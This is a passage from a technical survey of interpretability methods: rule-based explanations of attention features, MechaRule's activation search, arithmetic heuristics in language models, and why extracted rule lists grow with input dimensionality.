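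To test the rules, Friedman and colleagues picked 100 features at random from each head. For each feature, they collected the texts that activated it most out of 50,000, and an equal number of random texts that did not activate it. (The main text gives 100 of each kind and the appendix 150.) They used part of this set to rank the pairs and the rest to check how well the rules predicted whether the feature was active. They measured precision (the share of "active" predictions that were right), recall (the share of active cases that the rules identified) and F1 (which combines the two).

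They report that around 100 skip-grams describe a majority of the features well, but they don't set a cut-off for "well". The rules were less accurate in later layers, even with more skip-grams, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that the SAE's features may be a poor fit there. First-layer features correspond closely to single tokens, so people can read the rules as words. In later layers, each condition is itself a feature that needs a description. Tracing it back to words requires either longer and longer rules or ignoring the blocks of neurons between the attention layers.

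The test was fairly easy. Half the texts were positive, so predicting "active" every time would give an F1 of 0.67. The positive texts were the ones with the strongest activations, and the negative texts were random. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a test favours recall over precision, because random negative texts seldom resemble the positive ones.

A hundred skip-grams is also a long description of one feature. At that rate, describing all the features of all 144 heads would take about 29 million skip-grams.

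### Why the top examples hide absence rules

People usually interpret an SAE feature by reading the texts that activate it most. One feature in GPT-2 small activates at the end of web addresses, through the skip-gram "'://' ... 'com'", but stays low if the text contains "twitter". Its top examples are all web addresses, so a reader would reasonably conclude that it detects them and miss the exception.

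The token "com" has an attention score of 0.079 with "://" and 0.097 with "twitter", so "twitter" draws attention away from "://". The value scores are 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter". Because the value score for "twitter" is so close to zero, nearly all the suppression must come from the lost attention.

No top example mentions Twitter, because mentioning it keeps a text out of the top examples. Thousands of other words are also missing from them, so the reader has no reason to single out this one. Examples with zero activation would help only if they happened to include a web address containing "twitter".

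Friedman and colleagues looked for such distractors by taking each feature's best skip-gram and checking whether any other key feature had a higher attention score and a negative value score. This criterion is lenient, since even a value score of −0.007 counts as negative. Most features had a distractor, and distractors were more common in later layers. Even in the first layer, they affected more than a quarter of the features according to the paper's abstract, and more than a third according to its introduction.

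Between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained a skip-gram also contained its distractor, and the feature was less active in those texts on average. For features in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also added one to four copies of the distractor to the start of texts, and the activation fell further with each copy. They don't report testing neutral words, which would also take up some attention, so part of the fall may not depend on which word was added.

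Their accuracy test barely measures the absence rules. A skip-gram rule that ignores "twitter" gives wrong answers only on texts that contain both a web address and "twitter", and a random sample of inactive texts would include few of these.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the blocks of neurons between the attention layers in four language models as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It focused on Llama 3 8B, which represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token.

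Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the circuit using activation patching. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the output of one component with the output it had produced for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component mattered. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where blocks of neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. To check the circuit, they fixed every component outside the circuit at its average activation and measured the strength of the correct answer relative to the model's top answer. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the model with every component fixed at its average and 1 is the intact model.

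Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for each operation. Many of them had simple patterns. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues listed such patterns, which they call heuristics. They matched a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts that most strongly activated the neuron overlapped enough with those the heuristic predicted. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one heuristic.

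No single heuristic determines the answer. For example, "the result is between 150 and 180" leaves 31 candidates for 226 − 68. Adding "the result ends in 8" leaves 158, 168 and 178, and adding "the result is between 140 and 165" leaves only 158. In the model, each neuron slightly raises the scores of the numbers that fit its heuristic, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by zeroing all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. Most answers stayed correct because other heuristics still supported them. Removing neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to a prompt reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

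Prompts that the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than prompts it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. However, the neurons matched by the prompts it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

The extracted rule "the answer is the first number minus the second" would have high fidelity on the subtractions that the model gets right, but it can't predict the model's errors, and nothing in the model seems to carry it out. A description of the mechanism would have to list thousands of overlapping rules and their voting weights, much like the population of a learning classifier system.

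Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that the heuristics partly reflect the categories they chose to describe them. They defined these categories after looking at the neurons, so the 91% match is less informative than the ablations. Their account may also not apply to models that read numbers one digit at a time, since the methods people learn at school would be easier for those models to carry out.

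### How MechaRule works

Nikankin and colleagues named the heuristics by hand and relied on answers that fit into a single token. Sovrano and colleagues designed MechaRule to need neither. It takes a set of prompts and a test of whether the model succeeded on each one. For the arithmetic task, they used all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 299 with each of the four operations, leaving out zero for division. The method then has four steps:

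1. Propose conditions. A language model compares prompts that the tested model got right with prompts that it got wrong, and suggests conditions that might separate them, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". A program must be able to check each condition exactly. The researchers also supply a few conditions of their own.
2. Learn a splitting rule. RuleSHAP combines the conditions into rules that predict success, which divide the prompts into those that fit a rule and those that don't.
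3. Locate influential activations. The program replaces activations with their averages while the model writes its answer, and records how often the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An activation counts as influential if replacing it alone changes at least 20% of the answers on either side of the splitting rule.
4. Learn a rule for each one. For every influential activation, the program labels each prompt by whether replacing that activation changes the outcome. RuleSHAP then looks for a rule that predicts these labels.

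The rule in MechaRule's last step predicts when the answer depends on an activation, whereas the rules for OthelloGPT's neurons predict when a neuron is active.

Sovrano and colleagues call these activations neurons, but each is one number in the vector that a block of neurons adds to a token's vector. Every neuron in the block can contribute to that number, so these units differ from the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied.

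### Testing activations in groups

Before the third step, a quick gradient-based estimate selects candidate activations. For Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the three models, it kept all 43,008 activations of this type (1,536 in each of 28 layers). Testing each one separately on dozens of prompts would require millions of runs.

MechaRule therefore tests activations in groups, as a laboratory can mix blood samples from many people and retest only the mixtures that come out positive. It replaces a large group of activations in one layer. If the answers hardly change, it discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in two and tests each half the same way, until only single activations remain.

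Suppose 4 of 1,024 activations are influential and the test never errs. The first three rounds test 1, 2 and 4 groups, which is 7 tests. In the worst case, each of the four groups of 256 contains one influential activation. Eight more rounds of halving are needed to isolate them, with two tests per group in each round, or 64 tests. The total is 71 instead of 1,024. In general, with k influential activations among N candidates, the early rounds take about 2k tests and the later ones about 2k log₂(N/k). Ignoring constant factors, the number of tests is

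O(k log(N/k) + k)

which is a large saving only if k is much smaller than N.

The calculation assumes that a group tests positive exactly when it contains an influential activation. If a group with an influential activation tests negative, the search discards that activation along with the rest of the group. If many weak activations add up to a visible effect, a group with no influential activation can test positive. The search then keeps splitting that group, which adds unnecessary tests but doesn't discard any influential activations.

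Sovrano and colleagues found that the first assumption often holds when the model's original answer is correct, because one activation dominates its group. Replacing a group of 475 activations in layer 4 of Qwen2-7B cut accuracy on previously correct prompts to 1% or less, and replacing a single activation from that group cut it to 3% or less.

The assumption often fails when the model's original answer is wrong. Replacing one activation may correct the answer, but replacing several hundred at once will probably damage the calculation too much for the model to answer correctly, so the group shows no effect. This table compares the group search with exhaustive testing of the candidates on the arithmetic task. "Strongest" refers to activations that changed at least half the answers on one side of the splitting rule.

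| Model | Change in answer | Influential activations found | Strongest found | Share of exhaustive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | right to wrong | 120 of 160 | 48 of 48 | 1.96% |
| Qwen2-7B | wrong to right | 11 of 168 | 1 of 3 | 1.46% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | right to wrong | 38 of 38 | 17 of 17 | 2.63% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | wrong to right | 3 of 23 | 0 of 1 | 0.42% |
| GPT-J | right to wrong | 298 of 398 | 24 of 24 | 4.06% |
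| GPT-J | wrong to right | 10 of 16 | 7 of 8 | 0.41% |

Sovrano and colleagues also used MechaRule to study whether models refuse harmful requests, and their main figures combine the two tasks. The search found 129 of the 133 strongest activations (97.0%) with 2.14% of the tests that an exhaustive search would need. It found only 791 of the 1,198 influential activations (66.0%). The failures partly explain the low number of tests, since a search that discards most groups in the first few rounds runs fewer tests but misses influential activations.

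### How many activations get a rule

Across both tasks and all three models, MechaRule located 1,749 influential activations. Only 399 of them (23%) received a rule that covered at least 0.5% of the prompts and had a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70 with the observed changes on held-out prompts. When Sovrano and colleagues chose and scored the rules on the same data, 1,210 activations received such a rule.

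The arithmetic results were better than the total:

| Model | Accuracy on the task | Activations located | Good rule, held-out prompts | Good rule, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-J | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 |

The first row is strange because nearly three times as many of Qwen2-7B's rules passed on the held-out prompts as on the prompts used to choose them. Rules normally fit the data used to choose them at least as well as new data. The held-out prompts may have been easier to predict, or too few to give reliable scores. Either way, 114 of 135 is probably too favourable.

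The located activations affected the models' answers even without a rule. For every arithmetic prompt that a model got right, at least one of these activations made the answer wrong when replaced. For 72.8% of the prompts that Qwen2-7B got wrong, at least one made the answer right when replaced. These replacements don't provide a way to repair the model, because the activation that works differs from prompt to prompt, and finding it requires knowing the correct answer. Some corrections may also be due to chance, since there are 135 activations to try.

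To test whether the splitting rule helps, Sovrano and colleagues repeated the procedure with other ways of dividing the prompts. The original split led to 399 good rules on held-out prompts, while splits based on rules learned from shuffled outcomes led to only 124. Grouping prompts with similar activations led to 342, so most of the benefit is available without a splitting rule.

How an activation is replaced matters more. For Qwen2-7B on arithmetic, 135 activations had some rule, good or bad, in the main runs, which used averages for each position in the answer as replacements. Only 50 did when the replacement was the real value closest to each activation's overall average.

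The bag-of-heuristics account inspired MechaRule, but MechaRule's findings also match it less closely than one might expect. Of the 50 activations in Qwen2-7B whose replacement had the largest effect, 42 were in layers 3 and 4, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found the heuristics of Llama 3 8B in the middle and late layers. Of the 50 activations that the gradient-based estimate ranked highest, none were in layers 3 and 4, and 37 were in layer 27. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that such estimates favour components close to the output, while ablation identifies the components that are necessary for the answer. If replacing a single activation brings accuracy down to 3%, that activation can't be one small heuristic among thousands. It more likely carries something that many heuristics need, such as information about the numbers themselves.

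### Beside circuits and feature explanations

Circuit discovery and plain-language explanations of SAE features are the usual alternatives to both methods. They use different starting material and different checks on the results.

| Method | Starts from | Returns | Main cost | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-feature rules | The weights of a head and two trained SAEs | A list of skip-grams for each feature, and its distractors | Training an SAE for every head | Do the rules predict when the feature is active? |
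| MechaRule | A task, a test of success and proposed conditions | Influential activations, some with a rule for when they matter | Replacing groups of activations on many prompts | Does the rule predict which answers change? |
| Circuit discovery | One prompt or a set of similar ones | A set of connected parts | Patching or removing each part in turn | Does the behaviour survive with only the circuit, and disappear without it? |
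| SAE feature explanations | The texts that activate a feature most | A short description | Training an SAE, then several language-model calls per feature | Does the description predict which new texts activate the feature? |

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use both alternatives on the same small model, which they designed to be easy to interpret. It has five layers, and only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. They gave it the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", for which it predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. They ranked the neurons by their effect on this prediction and added them to a circuit until it worked on its own, judging it by

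faithfulness = P(eat) with only the circuit / P(eat) in the full model

completeness = P(eat) without the circuit / P(eat) in the full model

A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. For 14 of 15 further prompts, circuits of no more than 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median was 12 neurons.

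Neither score measures whether anyone understands the circuit. Korznikov and colleagues interpret theirs as a rule: if a named character who is hungry goes looking for something to do, predict a verb for eating. They wrote it after examining what each neuron responded to, and supported it by setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, which made "eat" and "ate" much less likely. However, the circuit was found for a single prompt, while a rule is meant to apply to every prompt that meets its conditions. A circuit also includes the connections between its parts, which a list of MechaRule's activations lacks.

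To explain each neuron, GPT-4o-mini read the texts that activated it most and wrote a description. It then used only the description to decide which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Its accuracy averaged 86.6% for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues tested neurons, but researchers commonly explain and score SAE features in the same way. Half of the 20 texts didn't activate the neuron, so this test has the same limitation as Friedman and colleagues' test, in that omitting a distractor from the description doesn't lower the score unless one of those texts happens to contain it.

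In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) object more broadly that a description of the texts that activate a feature doesn't specify what suppressing that feature would change in the model. They instead use the weights to work out what each feature does, including how it affects the queries and keys of the next attention layer. In two versions of Google's Gemma 2, only about a quarter of the features pushed the output clearly towards a group of related tokens. The exact share depends on their thresholds, but the result suggests that many features have effects inside the model that a phrase about their top texts would leave out.

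Rules and descriptions of SAE features also share the weakness that the features may not be the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues could check this in the sparse model, where the true units are known. They compared each neuron's output direction with the closest direction in an SAE's dictionary and found an average cosine similarity of 0.465. The average was 0.709 for a transcoder, which learns to predict a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. Friedman and colleagues suggest trying transcoders as the basis for their rules. If the SAE's features are wrong, a skip-gram can still predict when one of them is active, but it describes a quantity that the model doesn't use as a unit.

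### Larger models

The attention rules come only from GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. The largest model used with MechaRule has about 7 billion, and Sovrano and colleagues leave open whether the method works on larger ones. The bag-of-heuristics study included models up to Llama 3 70B, where removing the heuristics that fitted a prompt again did more damage than removing others. However, the study's heuristics came from categories that people had defined.

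Some later work has studied the components of attention rules in larger models without producing rule lists. Liu and Deng computed query and key effects for features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied why heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B attend to particular tokens. They choose a property, such as an item's category, and compare how queries and keys vary together when the property matches and when it doesn't. The difference isolates the directions that the head uses to match that property. One could write the result as a rule, "IF the item belongs to the category asked for THEN attend to it", but a person has to propose the property first, as with a probe.

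Short rules will work for a larger model only if a few pairs of features account for most of a head's attention. Two papers offer some evidence that this happens. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) computes the same kind of attention score for features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, and finds that few pairs interact strongly. In one example text, a single pair interacted far more strongly than the rest. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces how a model with sparse attention produces "small" as the opposite of "large". Five key-query pairs carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer.

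This doesn't hold for every head. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that during the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, attention in some heads came to depend on a few directions. This happened much less in other heads, possibly because more features play a role in them. Describing these heads would take far more than a short list of skip-grams.

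## Why rule descriptions grow with the number of dimensions

DeepRED produced an average of more than 16,000 rules for recognising letters, and describing a single attention feature in GPT-2 small can take 100 skip-grams. Rule lists become unreadable for four reasons. The number of possible cases multiplies with every added input, and conditions on single inputs fit slanted boundaries badly. The inputs may also mean nothing to a person, and people can check only a limited number of rules, even when each one is clear. Fixing one of these problems often makes another worse.

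### Counting the cases

If a rule learner divides each of n inputs into m intervals, the combinations of intervals form mⁿ separate regions. If a hospital classes each measurement as low, normal or high, five measurements give 243 regions and ten give 59,049. With ten intervals per input, ten inputs give 10¹⁰ regions.

This is an upper limit, because a rule that leaves out an input covers all of that input's intervals. For example, a rule with conditions on two of the ten inputs covers 10⁸ of the 10¹⁰ regions. A rule list comes close to the limit only if few regions can share a rule. Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators*, describe this worst case as a function that depends jointly on all its inputs and varies on a fine scale everywhere.

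Every rule for parity must test all n bits, because flipping any one of them changes the answer. Each rule therefore covers only one input. Half of the 2ⁿ possible inputs contain an odd number of 1s, so the DNF for "odd" needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules. For n = 20 that is 524,288 rules with 20 conditions each, and every additional bit doubles the number of rules.

### Short rules for 135 inputs

The length of the rule list depends on more than the number of inputs. A multiplexer with k address bits has 2ᵏ data bits, for a total of n = k + 2ᵏ bits. With k = 7, it has 135 bits and about 4 × 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, but each rule needs only eight conditions, seven for the address and one for the selected data bit.

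*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) measures the complexity of a rule set by adding up the lengths of its rules. By this measure, the 135-bit multiplexer is about 10,000 times simpler than 20-bit parity:

| Problem | Possible inputs | Rules for answer 1 | Conditions per rule | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit multiplexer | 64 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
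| 20-bit multiplexer | about 10⁶ | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| 135-bit multiplexer | about 4 × 10⁴⁰ | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 20-bit parity | about 10⁶ | 524,288 | 20 | 10,485,760 |

The short rules make the 135-bit problem solvable, but a program still has to find them. There are about two trillion ways to choose eight of the 135 bits, and only 128 of them are right. In *Reusing Building Blocks of Extracted Knowledge to Solve Complex, Large-Scale Boolean Problems*, Iqbal, Browne and Zhang could not get standard XCS to solve the problem, even after tuning its settings. They then replaced its conditions with code fragments, small logical expressions such as "bit 0 OR bit 1". The new system solved the 6-bit multiplexer first, then reused fragments from its best rules on the 11-bit version. It continued this way up to the 135-bit version, which it solved after about two million training cases.

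Alvarez, Nguyen and colleagues report in *A Layered Learning Approach to Scaling in Learning Classifier Systems* that ExSTraCS, which learns from cases labelled with the right answer, has also solved the 135-bit multiplexer. Its cap on conditions per rule does no harm on this problem as long as the cap is at least eight.

Standard XCS also did not fully solve a problem with only five inputs, which was to decide whether five bits contain more 1s than 0s. It averaged only 95% in tests by Iqbal and colleagues, although it had solved the 70-bit multiplexer when given a large enough population. The solution to the five-bit problem has ten rules for each answer, such as 1##11 → 1 and 11#1# → 1, and they are hard for XCS to learn because they overlap heavily. The version with code fragments reached 100%.

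However, code fragments make the rules harder to read. Each fragment can refer to up to four bits or earlier fragments, and those fragments can contain others. After five rounds of reuse, from the 6-bit problem to the 135-bit one, a single condition could in principle expand to 4⁶ = 4,096 references to bits. Alvarez and colleagues expect this approach to reach a computational limit eventually, because the expressions can become arbitrarily deep.

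Their own system learns general functions, such as converting the address bits to a number and looking up the bit at that position. The same short procedure works for a multiplexer of any size. But people had to design the sequence of lessons that led up to it, and interpreting an earlier version's output took two days of work.

### Boundaries at an angle

Even with two inputs, a rule list can be long if the boundary between two answers is at an angle to the axes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1 and the answer is "yes" whenever x₁ + x₂ > 1. The boundary is a diagonal line, but a rule with one interval per input covers a rectangle, so the rules can only approximate the line with a staircase. If they cut the square into k strips of equal width, the best staircase is wrong on 1/(4k) of the area, so reducing the error to 1% takes 25 rules.

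With a third input and the boundary x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5, the same accuracy requires a grid of 25 × 25 columns and more than 500 rules. A rule that could test the sum directly would need one condition in either case. The same problem occurs with on-off inputs. Describing the neuron with 20 equal weights in Towell and Shavlik's method requires 184,756 plain rules.

The problem is worse inside a network, where a feature is often a direction that involves many neurons. For example, if a property moves the activations by 1 unit along a direction spread evenly over 512 neurons, each neuron changes by only 1/√512, or about 0.044. Suppose half the cases have the property, and unrelated activity makes each neuron vary independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25. The best condition on any one neuron then classifies 53.5% of cases correctly, compared with 97.7% for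 a threshold on the weighted sum of all 512.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in an OthelloGPT vector, while a rule about individual neurons does not. This is one reason a probe can find a property such as "mine" that a short list of rules about those numbers might miss.

Superposition prevents us from solving the problem by rotating the axes so that each feature has its own axis. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 numbers, while the dictionary that Friedman and colleagues used for them has 24,576 directions. A 768-dimensional space can have only 768 axes at right angles to each other, so most of the directions would not line up with any axis.

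### Conditions that mean nothing to the reader

A short rule can still be useless as an explanation. Consider

- IF activation 1,407 > 0.3 THEN admit

This is exact, and a program can check it on any patient. But a physician learns nothing about the patient from it and so has no grounds for agreeing or disagreeing with it. In the myeloma data, by contrast, readers could tell from the name Control_3389 that something was wrong.

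The problem also occurs outside neural networks. A rule about the brightness of pixel 312 uses a real input, but a person looking at a photograph does not think in terms of single pixels.

The choice of conditions also affects the length of the list. The single condition "the number of 1s is odd" replaces 524,288 parity rules. For the naked-single neurons in the Sudoku network, one condition about the number of possible digits replaced 59,049 rules about rows, columns and boxes. A list may therefore be long only because its conditions are badly chosen. Better conditions shorten the list, but the reader has to learn what they mean.

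### How many rules people can use

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much longer readers take when a rule set has more lines or defines more new concepts. The rules described the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In a typical line, an alien that was "rainy and grumpy or calm" wanted "dairy or vegetables". One experiment used rule sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, and another used rule sets that defined 1, 3 or 5 new concepts.

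Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long on any question. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one they were given, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the recommendation.

Each additional line added 1.0 to 1.2 seconds to the time for a correct answer, and each new concept added about 6 seconds. Repeating the same input in several lines had no significant effect. The type of question mattered more than the length of the rule set: in the experiment on length, questions about a change took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, whereas going from two lines to ten added about 8 to 9 seconds. Someone disputing a decision often has to answer a question about a change, such as whether the hospital would still have admitted the patient if she had been younger.

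Readers were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. This suggests that shortening a list by inventing new terms can slow readers down. But each named concept appeared only twice in these rule sets, so naming it saved little reading. A name that replaces thousands of rules would surely be worth learning.

None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty made them slower rather than less accurate. The earlier *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) also found that new concepts and extra lines slowed readers much more than repeated inputs did.

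These experiments stop at ten lines, while the rule sets extracted from networks often have hundreds or thousands. If every line still took one second, finding the answer for one case in the 12,802 rules that NN2Rules extracted from its income network would take more than three and a half hours. This figure only illustrates the scale, since real readers would search the list or give up.

Checking a whole rule set is harder than applying it to one case. Checking whether any two rules contradict each other takes 45 comparisons for a set of ten rules and 499,500 for a set of 1,000. Each rule in the larger set may be clear, but a reader cannot keep the other 999 in mind while reading it.

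*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) compared models from five rule learners by asking students to understand a model and use it to predict two cases. Students took less than half as long with models from the paper's own method, which favours small models and allows several values in one condition, as with models from two older methods, CBA and RIPPER. The models differed in both size and format, so the result does not show how much of the time saved came from having fewer rules.

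Format also made a difference in an experiment described in *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), where people interpreted unordered if-then rules faster and more accurately than lists linked by "else". Lage and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. In 2021, *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* noted that nobody had yet fully investigated how the number, length and overlap of rules affect understanding. There is therefore no well-tested number of rules beyond which a set becomes unreadable.

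### Removing or combining inputs

The simplest remedy is feature selection, which removes inputs before or during learning. With ten intervals per input, reducing the number of inputs from 20 to 10 lowers the maximum number of regions from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰. Feature selection works well for genetic data in which most measurements are irrelevant.

Removing inputs from the whole dataset does not help with parity, where every bit matters in every case. It does not help with the 135-bit multiplexer either, because each bit matters in some cases, although the rules are short. The choice of inputs has to differ from rule to rule, as it does in a learning classifier system (LCS). When rules are extracted from a network, removing an input that the network uses also lowers the rules' fidelity to the network, even if that input is unrelated to the true outcome.

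Another option is to combine the inputs into fewer numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces them with weighted sums, starting with the one that varies most across the cases. Shiraishi and colleagues cite work by Behdad and colleagues in which PCA greatly reduced the population an LCS needed while maintaining its accuracy. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs and then reconstruct them, can also find nonlinear combinations.

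PCA can also turn a slanted boundary into a simple threshold if one of its components happens to be perpendicular to the boundary. But it ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, without considering the outcome. If the input bits of a multiplexer are independent and random, the data vary equally in every direction, so PCA provides no basis for dropping any of them.

Compression loses information, and any error in the compressed numbers carries over into the rules. It also makes the rules harder to understand. "Component 3 > 1.2" could refer to a weighted sum of 40 measurements, and a physician would have to know all 40 weights to interpret it. With an autoencoder, even the weights may not be enough, so the reader has to interpret a second network before reading the rules.

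### More flexible conditions

A rule learner can also keep all the inputs and use more flexible shapes than boxes. Ellipsoids can follow a curved boundary with fewer rules, and if they can tilt, they also fit slanted boundaries better. But each rule becomes more complicated. In 20 dimensions, a box has 40 numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each input. A tilted ellipsoid has 230, with 20 for its centre and 210 for its shape and orientation. An engineer can no longer read a fixed range for cement from the rule, because the permitted range depends on the other 19 inputs.

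Small neural networks can serve as even more flexible conditions. As with X-NCS, they shorten the list of rules but make it harder to read. According to Shiraishi and colleagues, the rules also take more computation to evaluate and evolve.

### SAE features as the vocabulary

SAE features address both the slanted boundaries and the meaningless conditions. In the example with 512 neurons, if the SAE had learned the right direction, the single condition "this feature is active" would replace a complicated combination of thresholds. If someone had also worked out that the feature stood for Canadian cities, people could understand the condition. Friedman and colleagues' skip-grams work this way.

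However, the dictionary increases the number of possible inputs to a rule. In GPT-2 small, the dictionary has 32 times as many features as the vector has numbers. Only a few features are active at a time, which helps keep individual rules short, but there are far more features to name and combine. The dictionary also reconstructs the vector only approximately, so rules about its features miss whatever it leaves out.

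An SAE may also split one property into several features. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, moved a handwritten digit across an image and found that a standard SAE kept switching between features as the digit moved. A rule about that digit would therefore need several features joined by OR. The kinds of features the SAE learned also depended on how many it could use at once, so a rule written for one setting may have no counterpart in another.

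Tolooshams and colleagues propose giving each feature a map of where it is active instead of a single number. With these maps, the same features remained active as the digit moved. This reduces the number of features for images, but each condition now has to include where a feature is active as well as whether it is. They concentrated on image data, so it is unclear how much the approach would help with a language model.

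### Rules with one input each

The Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier System (KACS), which Shiraishi and colleagues introduced in 2026, restricts each rule to a single input. It relies on a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. For n ≥ 2, any continuous function of n inputs between 0 and 1 can be built from addition and functions of one number:

f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σₚ ψ_{q,p}(xₚ) )

Here q runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n. Each inner function ψ transforms one input. The results are added up, and each outer function Φ transforms one of the totals. Multiplication shows how this can represent an interaction:

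x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The right-hand side only adds and subtracts the inputs and then transforms each result separately. For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, it gives ¼(1.21 − 0.01) = 0.30, which equals 0.6 × 0.5.

KACS learns a separate group of rules for each inner and outer function. A rule has one interval and a linear formula with two weights, for example:

- IF x₃ is between 0.2 and 0.4 THEN output 0.1 + 0.7x₃

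There are n(2n + 1) inner functions and 2n + 1 outer ones. If each needs m rules, the total is

2mn² + 3mn + m

For m = n = 10, this gives 2,310 rules, compared with 10¹⁰ regions. For m = 10 and two inputs, it gives 150 rules, compared with 100 regions, so at this m there are fewer rules than regions only with three or more inputs.

In principle, this structure can also represent 20-bit parity with 40 rules. Twenty rules would each add one bit to a total, which gives the number of 1s. Another 20 would form a zigzag that alternates between 0 and 1 as the total rises from 0 to 20. The structure can represent the slanted boundary just as easily, since the total can be x₁ + x₂.

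The comparison with mⁿ assumes that the one-dimensional functions need no more intervals than the original function needs for each input. The theorem guarantees that suitable functions exist, but they may be complicated enough to need more. Shiraishi and colleagues also prove that KACS can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as required, but the proof does not show that training will find the right rules or that a small number of rules will be enough.

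They compared KACS with XCSF, the LCS that predicts numbers using rules that each have a box and a linear formula. Both systems had a limit of 6,400 rules, counting copies. The table shows five of the eight tasks, the first two of which are artificial functions. It gives the average absolute error on new cases, with outputs scaled to between −1 and 1.

| Task | Inputs | Rules, XCSF | Rules, KACS | Weights, XCSF | Weights, KACS | Error, XCSF | Error, KACS |
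|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastrigin | 10 | 4,162 | 1,341 | 45,780 | 2,681 | 0.264 | 0.235 |
| Cross | 10 | 4,130 | 1,429 | 45,430 | 2,857 | 0.325 | 0.233 |
| Airfoil noise | 5 | 2,224 | 1,417 | 13,350 | 2,834 | 0.148 | 0.114 |
| Power plant output | 4 | 1,953 | 1,924 | 9,764 | 3,848 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Cooling load of buildings | 8 | 2,925 | 1,012 | 26,330 | 2,023 | 0.085 | 0.102 |

KACS was significantly more accurate than XCSF on five of the eight tasks, with no significant difference on the other three. It used 6% to 40% as many weights. In a further test with 20 inputs and a higher rule limit, KACS was again more accurate and used only about 2% as many weights, which is the low end of the reported 2% to 40% range.

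The range is for weights in the formulas, and the reduction in the number of rules was smaller. An XCSF rule for ten inputs has 11 weights and a KACS rule has two, so with the same number of rules KACS would use 18% as many weights. KACS had between 32% and 99% as many rules as XCSF on the eight tasks, and 26% as many in the test with 20 inputs. Neither system had compaction, which might have shortened both lists of rules.

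XCSF produced far fewer than 10¹⁰ rules on the functions with ten inputs. Its population limit capped the number of rules, and the 900 training cases could fall in at most 900 of the regions. In practice, a system that reaches its rule limit or runs out of data becomes less accurate instead of producing an extremely long list of rules.

KACS had too few rules as the number of inputs grew. For 20 inputs it has 861 functions to learn, which leaves about seven rules for each under the standard rule limit. Its error on the Cross function rose to 1.25, worse than always predicting zero. Raising the limit to 19,680 cut the error to 0.197, compared with 0.283 for XCSF. Shiraishi and colleagues derived the higher limit from this one function, so it may not suit others.

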